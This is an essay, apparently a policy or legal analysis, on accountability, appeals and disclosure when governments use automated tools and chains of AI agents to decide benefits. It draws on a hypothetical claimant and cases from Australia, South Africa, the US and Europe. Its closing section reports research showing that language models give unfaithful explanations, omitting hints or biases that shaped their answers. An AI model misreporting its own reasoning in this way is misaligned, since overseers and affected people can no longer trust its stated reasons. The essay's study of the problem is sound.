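In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, management professor Michael Santoro (2026) describes an "oversight fallacy", in which a reviewer at the end of the chain checks results while earlier choices about objectives and data go unexamined. Even a more careful review by the official would not have changed the cutoff for a match. Santoro wants agencies, before they deploy a system, to set limits on what it may do, including thresholds that send a case to a human. His main example is an imaginary city,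 so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails. The operator protects the system and the reputation of those who built it.

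One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, for which the operators got much of the early blame. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reasonably took this to mean the valve was closed. Maria's official was in a similar position, because the letter reported a job when the matching agent had found only a probable link.

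Operators can also be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking away from the road, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but the company had also decided to rely on one person to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened.

The public scandals described above don't fit Elish's pattern well. The corruption findings after Robodebt concerned senior officials, and the Dutch cabinet resigned. But both outcomes followed powerful inquiries. If Maria is the only person who complains, her agency might find that the official made a mistake, offer retraining and leave the matching agent unchanged. The crumple zone is probably a bigger danger in isolated cases like hers than in national scandals.

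Organisations can also shift blame to one another. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm.

### What a named official would need

There are still good reasons to keep the official. Software has no duties, so somebody has to be able to stop a decision, explain it and put it right. If the whole agency is responsible, there may also be nobody inside it whose job is to check. The Robodebt commission could ask the head of internal reviews why she hadn't read an important ruling because reading such rulings was part of her job. A named official is useful in this way if the person is able to do the job.

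An official's approval is only a formality unless the official has the power to override the decision. Maria's official has this power, whereas Australian aged care assessors were for months unable to change their tool's results.

Officials also need access to the evidence from earlier in the chain, which is where Maria's agency fails most clearly. Passing on the 0.72 score would give the official a reason to look further, but the score alone wouldn't show whether Maria was one of the 28 in 100. For that, the official would need the payroll record itself, with its birth date and address, and perhaps the employer's phone number.

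Officials need enough time on each case to use this evidence. If a proper check takes five minutes, an official can do 12 an hour, and the agency would need 25 times as many officials to check everyone. It could avoid most of that work by using the score to choose which matches to check properly. If 30 of every 300 matches were weak, spending five minutes on each of those and 12 seconds on each of the others would take about 3.4 hours, compared with 25 hours to check all 300 properly. Under the ICO's draft criteria, the 270 quick approvals would probably still count as solely automated, so the agency should give those people the corresponding safeguards. This seems better than pretending that an official had considered every case.

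Finally, officials need protection when they disagree with the software. At Maria's agency, an official who spends five minutes checking one case falls 24 cases behind a colleague who doesn't. A wrong override is also easier to blame on the official than a wrong approval, which looks like everyone else's approvals. Managers could reduce the pressure to approve by not counting time spent on checks against an official's targets, and by reviewing a sample of approvals as closely as overrides.

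## What can an appeal examine?

If the official approves the false match anyway, Maria Silva will need someone else to correct it. She might ask the agency to reconsider, go to a tribunal or a court, or complain to an ombudsman. Some of these bodies have no power to restore her grant, even if they agree with her completely.

### Four routes

In an internal review, another official in the same agency reconsiders the decision. The reviewer can usually accept new documents and change the result, but normally has to follow the agency's policies. If Maria complains that the agency accepts matches that are too weak, she is asking the reviewer to overrule the people who set the cutoff.

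In merits review, an independent tribunal decides the case afresh. An Australian tribunal generally has the same powers as the original decision-maker and no others. If a statute makes a software result binding on the decision-maker, the tribunal may have to accept it too.

A court conducting judicial review mostly considers the material the decision-maker had, so it may not consider a document that Maria finds later. One exception comes from *E v Home Secretary* (2004), in which the English Court of Appeal accepted that a court can set aside a decision based on a mistake about an established fact, if the mistake affected the outcome and the claimant was not to blame for it. A mix-up between two people with the same name could qualify, because their birth dates would prove the mistake.

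An ombudsman investigates how an agency behaves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2026) can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, and according to its staff guidance, even a single complaint can point to a systemic problem. The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot order them.

The table gives the usual position in countries such as Australia and Britain. Particular statutes often differ.

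| | Internal review | Merits review | Judicial review | Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it take new evidence? | Usually | Usually | Rarely | Yes, it gathers its own |
| Can it question the data? | Yes | Yes | Only if the error made the decision unlawful | Yes |
| Can it question the rule inside the software? | Rarely, if the rule is agency policy | Yes, unless the rule is itself law | Yes, if the rule conflicts with the law | Yes |
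| Can it substitute a result? | Usually | Yes, within the original decision-maker's powers | Rarely; it usually sends the case back | No |
| Does its decision bind the agency in other cases? | No | No | Yes, on points of law | No |

Maria would probably do best at the tribunal, but the agency could then leave the matching agent unchanged, as Human Services did with income averaging. A court could make the agency change its practice, but might send Maria's own case back to the officials who got it wrong.

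An ombudsman can examine almost anything, but its influence depends on whether agencies do what it recommends. The Commonwealth and ACT Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (2022) followed up 77 recommendations from reports published between mid-2019 and mid-2021. Agencies had accepted 73 of them and implemented 32. Some of the rest may have needed more time. The Ombudsman can also find that an agency broke the law, as it did over the cancelled jobseeker payments, but this finding doesn't have the force of a court's declaration.

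The row about rules needs some adjustment for AI agents. There may be no written rule for how Maria's matching agent weighs a name against an address, but people chose the cutoff for a match and decided not to pass the score on. A court could hold that a match with a confidence of 0.72 isn't enough to end a grant, even if it didn't know how the agent arrived at the number. That ruling would help everyone with a similarly weak match. An agent that misreads a certain kind of payslip more often than others would be harder to challenge, because the claimant would need evidence from many cases and the court would have no written rule to declare unlawful.

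### South Africa's relief grant

A South African case shows how much the rules of an appeal can matter. The country introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves. About 8 million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). It pays 370 rand a month, less than half the official food poverty line of 855 rand.

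The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the grant's regulations in the High Court. Twala (2025) gave the judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The case did not concern one person's rejection, so the court could directly examine the rules that applied to everybody.

People had to apply online, declare that they lacked means and answer questions about their income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) could then check applicants against government databases, including those of the home affairs department, the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It could also ask an applicant's bank how much money had come into the account that month. If the amount was more than 624 rand, SASSA refused the grant.

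When the two checks disagreed, the bank check prevailed. The government defended this by arguing that a bank account gave the most accurate picture of a person's finances. Suppose a man has no job, and his sister sends him 700 rand to pay for their mother's medicine. The databases correctly show no wages, but the bank check finds the 700 rand and SASSA rejects him. Twala found that the check did not consider why someone had deposited money, or that some families share an account. SASSA itself had called the check a blunt instrument in its reports.

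Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. A former student could still appear in the student aid records, and SASSA would reject their application without checking why they were listed. The applicants cited a 2021 study by the research unit SALDRU, which estimated that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people.

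A rejected applicant had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appointed. The regulations barred the applicant from submitting "any evidence or information" that SASSA had not received with the application, and the application form did not let people upload anything beyond what it asked for. The form had no place for the receipt for the medicine, so the man in the example could not submit it with the application or on appeal.

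In court, the government conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing with new evidence. But it also relied on this wider appeal, which did not yet exist, to defend other parts of the system. The Treasury argued that appeals would correct wrongful exclusions, and the government's lawyers said appeals would resolve conflicts between the two checks. Twala thought even a wider appeal would take too long for people in this position.

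He declared both kinds of checks and the rule that people could apply only online unconstitutional and invalid. To fix the appeal, he deleted the word "not" from the clause saying that applicants "may not" submit new evidence. He also defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, and limited financial support to regular payments that a person has a legal right to receive. Under these definitions, the sister's 700 rand would not count.

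Twala also struck down a rule that let SASSA stop paying once the year's budget ran out. Every month, SASSA paid 10% to 15% of successful applicants late or not at all, and he declared this unlawful. He found the grant and the income limit too low to be constitutional, but left it to the government to set new amounts. He gave it four months to produce a plan, though it had asked for about two years.

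The applicants did not win on every point. Twala thought the form could legitimately ask about gifts and other help, as long as SASSA did not treat them all as income. He made no separate order about conflicts between the checks, presumably because he had struck down both.

This judgment reached much further than an individual appeal could. When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, the number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month, a change that a tribunal correcting one file at a time could hardly have dealt with. Even so, the court did not decide whether any particular person qualified for the grant. South African courts also do not ask whether the government could have chosen a better method, only whether its method is rationally connected to its purpose and otherwise lawful. Twala concluded that the checks failed even this undemanding test because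 they excluded people the grant was meant for.

### When 99 appeals in 100 fail

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The court still hadn't ruled by 25 November, according to Damons. An appeal normally suspends a court's order in South Africa, so the old rules have probably stayed in force.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told the judges that database errors wrongly exclude up to 33% of people. He also said that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% of these appeals fail, which he called "a massive red flag".

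A good tribunal will refuse nearly all appeals if nearly all the people who appeal are ineligible, so a high refusal rate does not by itself show that an appeal system is broken. But for every refusal in this system to be right, at most 10,000 of the million people who appeal each month could be eligible. That is hard to believe if the databases are nearly as bad as the applicants claim. Even if the databases wrongly excluded only a tenth of 13 million eligible people, almost none of those 1.3 million could be among the people who appeal.

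A simpler explanation is that the tribunal relies on the same databases. The department's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, told the court that it checks appeals against information from them. The tribunal will therefore tend to repeat the databases' errors, and would refuse most people who had been wrongly rejected, as well as those rightly rejected.

Van Eeden added that applicants learn why they were rejected and can correct the relevant database record before the tribunal checks it. This might work for the former student if the student aid scheme updates its records promptly. Twala had already called it absurd to make applicants responsible for maintaining the government's databases.

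### Running the case again

Van Eeden's remedy would not help Maria. She has no entry to update, because the payroll register correctly lists a different Maria Silva who has a job. The mistake arose only when the matching agent linked the two women, and the agent may link them again if an appeal sends her case through the same chain.

A rerun isn't a good appeal just because the agents might give a different answer the second time. Suppose 1,000 people lose their grants because of matches with a confidence of 0.72, and all of them appeal. About 280 of the matches are wrong. If a rerun drops one match in ten at random, 100 people will win their appeals, but only about 28 of them will have been wrongly matched. The other 72 or so really do have a job. About 252 wrongly matched people will lose again.

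A reviewer who decides afresh starts from the question in the statute, which is whether Maria has a job. The match is then one piece of evidence among others. She might bring bank statements that show no wages. Suppose 95% of people without a job could produce such statements, but only 10% of people with one could, because they are paid in cash or into another account. Assume also that Maria has a job only if the match is right. The probability that she has a job then falls from 72% to

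(0.72 × 0.10) / (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.95) = 0.072 / 0.338 ≈ 21%.

The reviewer could probably resolve the remaining questions by phoning the employer to check the other woman's birth date. The reviewer doesn't need to know which agent made the mistake, or even that there was more than one agent.

What an appeal can examine depends on what the reviewer sees. If the appeal file begins with "employed: yes", or another AI agent has summarised it that way, a conscientious person could decide the case afresh and repeat the error. People keep the right to a human reviewer under the NDIS amendments, but that right would be of limited use if the reviewer saw only the chain's conclusions. To correct Maria's case, the reviewer has to go back past the first handoff to the payroll record itself.

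Rerunning is more useful once somebody has found the fault. If the tribunal restores Maria's grant, the agency could make the matching agent compare birth dates and run all 1,000 cases through it again. This should quickly identify most of the other people who were linked to a stranger, and officials could then look at their cases properly. The agency should do this, because deciding all 1,000 cases afresh would take much longer.

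### An assessment that staff could not change

In the South African appeals, the rules kept out new evidence. By contrast, someone can correct the evidence used by an Australian assessment tool for older people, but nobody can simply replace the tool's result.

The Integrated Assessment Tool decides how much help older Australians get under Support at Home, a government programme that funds home care. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then sets a funding level and another sets the person's priority in the queue. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it is much closer to Robodebt than to a chain of AI agents.

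Assessors lost the power to override the tool's results on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect. Officials told a Senate hearing that the government had made that decision in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had expected to keep the final say. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

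The department received 989 requests for review in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition politician that cites departmental officials. The monthly average rose from about 14 to about 198. Even a good new system will attract some complaints, and only about one person in 210 asked for a review, based on the minister's estimate of half a million assessments a year. But many frail people probably don't appeal even when the result is wrong.

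Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This suggests that a review is worth having, but the rate can't be applied to all assessments, because people are more likely to ask for a review if they have a good case.

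Reviewers could change so many results, even though assessors could not override any, probably because a reviewer can correct the answers and run the tool again. Suppose an assessor records that a woman can shower alone, but her daughter shows that the woman has fallen twice while trying. The reviewer can correct that answer, and the tool may move her to a higher funding level. But if every answer is right and the tool still gives her too little funding, running it again won't help.

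If a tribunal has only the powers of the original decision-maker, and that person couldn't depart from the tool, the tribunal probably can't either. It could hear new evidence about the falls but might have to put that evidence through the tool. Brennan and colleagues had a similar worry about tribunals in the NDIS.

The quality of the rule then becomes very important. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that the tool combines 11 separate instruments, each with its own error rate, and that the errors compound. If each instrument were right 98% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only about 80% of assessments. A reviewer who can only recheck the answers cannot correct an error in how the tool combines them.

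### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the tool, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered it unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Staff had by then gained some room to depart from "clearly incorrect" results, so this exception must be narrow. The Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

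The report also criticised how little the department had explained about the tool. The report did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. An ombudsman's power to examine a rule is therefore not enough on its own. Someone with clinical expertise would also have to compare the tool's results with what a sample of people needed.

The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to inform changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Critics say that nobody tested the algorithm before its launch. The department's and the critics' accounts could both be accurate, because a trial can show that the questions work without showing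 that the funding levels are right.

The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reports that the government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations, but not the general override. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, argued that there had "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. This argument is weak because that person can't change the result.

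Rae's alternative is an escalation route due to start on 11 January 2027. If an assessor advises that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions, an official in the department can accept the advice and allow a different, clinically informed assessment. This allows a fresh decision, but only for people whose conditions the tool can't properly assess. A person with ordinary needs and a bad result would apparently have to rely on a corrected rerun. Rae accepts that the system "is not always getting it right".

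A Senate committee disagreed with the government's approach, and its interim report called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

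### Consistency and cost

The Australian department's best argument is that aged care funding is limited and a standard tool shares it out consistently. If assessors can override the tool, a person with a generous assessor or a persistent family might get more than someone else with the same needs. The extra money could also mean a longer wait for another person. This risk is real, and people who get less or wait longer because of an override will rarely know it.

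But identical results are fair only if the answers include everything that matters. Two people may give the same answers while one of them has a condition the questions don't cover. The department would then be wrong to treat them alike, and it would make the same mistake with everyone who has that condition. It could limit favouritism in other ways, either by requiring written reasons for each override and comparing how often different assessors override decisions, or by leaving the final decision to a small central team, as the escalation route does. Neither approach requires limiting that route to complex cases.

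Rae also says that the median wait for an assessment has fallen to under a month, from as long as ten months under the old system. A shorter wait matters to someone who can't safely live at home without help. But the wait depends on how many assessors there are and how the government organises them, so removing the override may not have caused the drop. Recording an assessor's disagreement with a result might take a few minutes, since the assessor has already done the interview.

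Cost is a more serious objection in South Africa. Van Eeden told the judges that the online system reaches 15 million people a month and that officials could never do the same work by hand. He warned that if SASSA had to change its checks, payments would stop while it redesigned the programme. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury told the court that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. This is about four times the cost of paying 370 rand a month to 8 million people.

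Most of that money would go to people who qualify under the court's reading of the law. The cost is a reason for parliament to reconsider who should qualify and how much they should get, but it does not justify inaccurate appeals. Twala made a related point when he accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud but rejected those meant to save money by excluding eligible people.

The work of deciding appeals is easier to estimate. If an official spent 15 minutes on each of a million appeals a month, the work would take 250,000 hours, or about 1,670 officials working 150 hours each, for a programme that pays out roughly 3 billion rand a month. That is a lot for a government short of money, though far fewer officials than it would need to decide 15 million cases by hand. Many appeals would take less time because the person offers no evidence that could change the result. Some presumably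 come from the same people month after month, and properly correcting a false record could prevent the next appeal.

Allowing new evidence would also make fraud easier than it is under automated checks, because some people could submit forged documents. SASSA could reduce that risk by verifying a sample of documents and any that look doubtful. It seems better to accept some fraud than to refuse to look at anyone's receipt, especially when the government has conceded that the appeal should be wider.

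The consistency argument is even weaker for AI agents, because their results can vary from run to run. An agency that wanted to stop its officials from overriding a chain of agents could first run Maria's file through the chain 100 times. If the chain ended her grant in 70 runs and continued it in 30, the agency couldn't defend a ban on overrides by arguing that officials would be less consistent.

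## What must the agency disclose to the person affected?

A reviewer can correct Maria Silva's case by checking the payroll record, but someone has to tell the reviewer to look there. Maria can't, because her letter doesn't mention the register. Her chances on appeal therefore depend partly on what the agency tells her beforehand.

### The duty to give reasons

Many legal systems require public bodies to explain decisions that go against someone, although the source and strength of the duty differ. Dutch administrative law requires an agency to state sound reasons for its decisions. English judges have never recognised a general duty to give reasons, but they require them when a decision would be unfair without them, and many statutes also require reasons. In the United States, constitutional due process normally requires a state to tell people why it is cutting a benefit they are entitled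 to.

Under Australia's main judicial review statute, many people affected by a decision can ask for a written statement of the findings on important facts, the evidence for those findings and the reasons for the decision. Separating these is useful for chains of AI agents. Maria's letter tells her the finding that she has a job and its consequence, but it leaves out the evidence, which is the part she could show to be wrong.

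Reasons also help people decide whether to appeal. Someone who does have a job and sees the correct payroll entry in the letter will probably not appeal.

### Idaho's unexplained budgets

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. Judge Lynn Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes how the state set each person's budget. An assessor interviewed the person and usually a relative or guardian, scored the person's abilities in a booklet, copied the scores onto worksheets by hand and entered the results in a computer form. Software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94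 before further adjustments. The software then exported the final figure into a notice.

When Idaho cut people's Medicaid budgets in 2011, its notices didn't explain the reductions. In 2014, Judge Winmill rejected a later version of the notice because it listed factors that might have affected a person's budget without saying which ones had (The Spokesman-Review, *On Medicaid cuts*, 2014). An injunction kept budgets at their old level in the meantime, and a federal appeals court upheld its extension to everyone in the programme (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015).

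The state's third attempt had a box for changes that the assessor had "observed or verified". Suppose an assessor changes a man's score for dressing because a care worker reported that he had improved. If the assessor ticks that box and writes nothing else, the man won't know whose word to dispute. Winmill rejected this version too. He suggested one box for what the assessor saw and another for what the assessor learned from others, with a required explanation for the second. The entry "employed: yes" in Maria's file has the same defect, because it doesn't identify the source of the information.

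The explanation mattered more because the software was unreliable. The state had built it on only 733 of 3,512 records, mostly because the rest had errors or gaps. State staff estimated that 10% to 15% of people got too little. Before the state stopped letting staff reconsider budgets, they raised 62% of the ones they reviewed.

Winmill also recognised that an explanation is of little use to someone who can't act on it. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and one service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice. He ordered the state to plan how to find each person a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. He did not decide how to repair the software, because the experts disagreed. The parties later proposed a settlement under which the state would design a new tool with input from the people affected, according to US District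 Court for the District of Idaho's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*.

### Houston's uncheckable scores

Teachers in Houston could not recalculate the scores that put their jobs at risk, whereas people in Idaho could at least see the amounts that the software added and subtracted. SAS, a private company, compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test results with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Anyone below −2 got the lowest of five ratings, so a teacher at −2.01 was rated lower than one at −1.99. The school district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

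The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), by Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, applied an older rule that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error. The school district gave teachers a general account of the method and a list of their pupils, which wasn't enough to reproduce a score. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores even with much greater access to the code, and the school district never checked them.

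The scores also depended on one another. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everybody else's results. Smith concluded that a teacher couldn't verify her own score without the data behind all the others. Maria's case is simpler in this respect, because her match doesn't depend on anyone else's. But if an agency ranked claimants by risk and investigated the top 1,000, none of them could verify their own ranking without the other claimants' data.

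The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith found it unbelievable that an officer could freely ignore the score the district used to define ineffective teachers. An agency that cites its official's approval in a case like Maria's might get a similar answer.

The ruling has two limits. Smith refused to end the case in the district's favour before a trial, but he did not finally decide it for the teachers. He also distinguished between calculating a score correctly and measuring good teaching, and sided with the district on the second point because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Maria might similarly have a right to check whether the matching agent followed its procedure, but no right to a better procedure.

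The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed to stop using the method and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### The assumptions inside AERIUS

The Dutch AERIUS case concerned farms near protected peatland. Nitrogen from livestock damages such areas, and a national programme allowed new emissions on the assumption that total nitrogen deposition would fall. Authorities had to use the AERIUS software to calculate how much nitrogen each farm would add. An environmental group challenged the permits of six farms.

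The Raad van State observed in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017) that such a system can be a "black box" to someone who wants to challenge a decision, which puts that person at a disadvantage against the government. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in time, in a suitable form and without being asked, so that people could assess them or have someone else do so.

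The government had already published 190 factsheets about the software, but nothing in the documents showed how the deposition forecast took account of the concentration of ammonia in the air, which hadn't fallen since 2000. Deposition was supposed to fall by 295 moles per hectare per year between 2012 and 2020, with 245 of those coming from existing policies. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten defects of this kind, including missing calculations behind the threshold below which a farm needed no permit. It also argues that the ruling continued an existing line of cases. In 2015 the same court had required a minister to supply the data behind a noise study of a Groningen road, even though the minister considered the files too large to attach.

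The judges imposed the duty on the ministers "in this case", which concerned a shared environmental model, not a judgement about a person. Every permit relied on the same assumptions, so one publication could serve everybody. The grant agency could similarly publish the cutoff for a match, the fields its agent compares and the error rate it has measured. It can't publish in advance what an agent will infer from Maria's file, so she also needs an individual explanation.

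### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because she failed an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the EU's Court of Justice what the firm had to provide.

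The Court of Justice of the European Union set the standard in a ruling on a firm's automated credit assessment. The firm had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer could understand which of her personal data it had used, and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It might also be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough. A detailed description of every step would not be enough either, because it would not be concise or intelligible, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

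This seems to conflict with the Houston ruling, in which teachers were disadvantaged by not having the code and data, only because the two courts were dealing with different needs. A person has to understand what happened before she can decide whether to dispute it, and an expert may then need the technical material to prove that she is right. Maria needs an explanation so that she doesn't have to hire somebody to find out why she lost her grant, and the technical material so that she doesn't have to take the agency's account on trust.

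The word "actually" matters for AI agents because a general description of how the matching agent is supposed to work would not show what it did with Maria's record. But the ruling applies to decisions that count as automated under the GDPR, so her agency could again argue that its official made the decision. She would also have to ask for the information, whereas the Dutch ministers had to publish theirs without being asked.

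### When the supplier claims a secret

All three kinds of disclosure can conflict with a supplier's commercial interests. In Houston, Smith accepted that the teachers could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. His solution was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact, since the district did not have to dismiss people based on scores it couldn't explain.

In Idaho, the publisher of the assessors' booklet objected that copies would damage its business and help people prepare their answers. The state let people look at the booklet but banned it from appeal hearings. Winmill thought the ban made it impossible to prove a scoring error. He proposed admitting only the pages a person needed, under a confidentiality order.

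The EU ruling lets a firm that claims a trade secret submit the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access as a general rule. Antunes (2025) describes the Austrian provision at issue as excluding access almost automatically.

Winmill's approach seems best for a benefits appeal, because the claimant can use the material at the hearing. A confidential inspection might satisfy a regulator without telling Maria anything she could answer. There may also be little to protect in her case, since the name of the register and a score of 0.72 reveal almost nothing about how a supplier built its agent.

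### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which applies whether or not software made the decision alone. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer owes this explanation, so Maria would not have to find out which company supplied the agents.

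Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also covers several uses in asylum and migration. Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure, allows for exceptions in other laws, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

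The better reading of the Act is that the match is a main element of the decision, whether or not the matching agent is itself a high-risk system. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. An agency might put the matching agent in that category and explain only the eligibility agent. That explanation would be accurate but useless to the person affected, because it would show only that the agent applied the rule correctly to "employed: yes".

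The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI have moved the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It seems safer to assume that people can't rely on Article 86 until then, because the provision that makes a benefits system high-risk is among those postponed. Somebody might argue that Article 86 already applies, since the delay covers the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring many of their older systems into line.

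### What Maria would need to know

Together, these rulings suggest what an explanation of a decision by a chain of AI agents should contain, although none of them concerned such a chain. The explanation should identify the sources the chain used and report each intermediate finding that affected the outcome, with the confidence the agent assigned to it. It should also state the rule that turned the findings into a decision and what would have changed the result.

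The agency might send Maria this letter:

> Dear Ms Silva,
>
> We are ending your disability grant on 1 March because you have a job. We reached this decision after carefully considering information from several sources, with the help of advanced technology. If you disagree, you may appeal within 28 days.

She learns that the agency used technology, which might satisfy a simple rule on disclosing automation, but she can't tell what to dispute. An adequate letter would be longer:

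> Dear Ms Silva, we plan to end your disability grant on 1 March because we believe you have a job, but we may have confused you with someone else. On 3 February, our matching software found a Maria Silva in the national payroll register who works for Northgate Bakery. It compared names and towns, but not dates of birth, and estimated a 72% chance that you are the same person. In our tests, about 28 of every 100 matches with this score were wrong. A second program then applied the rule that we may end a grant if the recipient has a job. We have no other evidence that you work. An official approved this letter but did not check the match. If you don't work for Northgate Bakery, call us before 1 March. We will compare your date of birth with the one in the register and keep paying you while we check. If the dates differ, your grant will continue. You can also ask for a record of each step,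 or appeal to the tribunal within 28 days.

With the second letter, Maria could probably resolve the matter in one phone call. It names the employer but leaves out the other woman's address and date of birth, because the agency can compare those itself without revealing them to a stranger.

An agency might be embarrassed to send this letter, and that is one of the best arguments for requiring it, because a manager who has to tell people that nobody checked a match with a 28% chance of error would probably have someone check it. A more serious objection is that hardly anybody would read a letter covering ten steps with five findings each. The agency could include the findings that decided the outcome and supply the rest on request. The letter should still explain more than the Ombudsman found people were told in Australian aged care.

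Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, doubt that agencies can rely mainly on individual explanations. They argue that automated results are often easier to understand in aggregate, and that too many new rights to challenge individual decisions could paralyse agencies. They would pool most appeals, publish performance data and make agencies correct the decisions of everyone affected by an error. These measures would be better at finding errors that no single claimant could see from a letter. But the agency doesn't know that Maria has never worked at the bakery, and a good letter is the easiest way to get that information from her.

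### When an agent writes its own reasons

If an agency has the eligibility agent explain its own output, the explanation might not be faithful, meaning that it might not describe what actually produced that output. It would still be fluent and would probably mention the right statute.

A model's explanation of an earlier answer is a new output, and it may not describe the computation that produced that answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one.

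Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In one experiment from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" for new questions too, and justified it with other arguments. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

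Newer models trained specifically for reasoning did better but still left out a lot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An agent that disclosed a hidden influence at Claude's rate would omit it from its stated reasons in 75 of every 100 claims whose outcome it changed.

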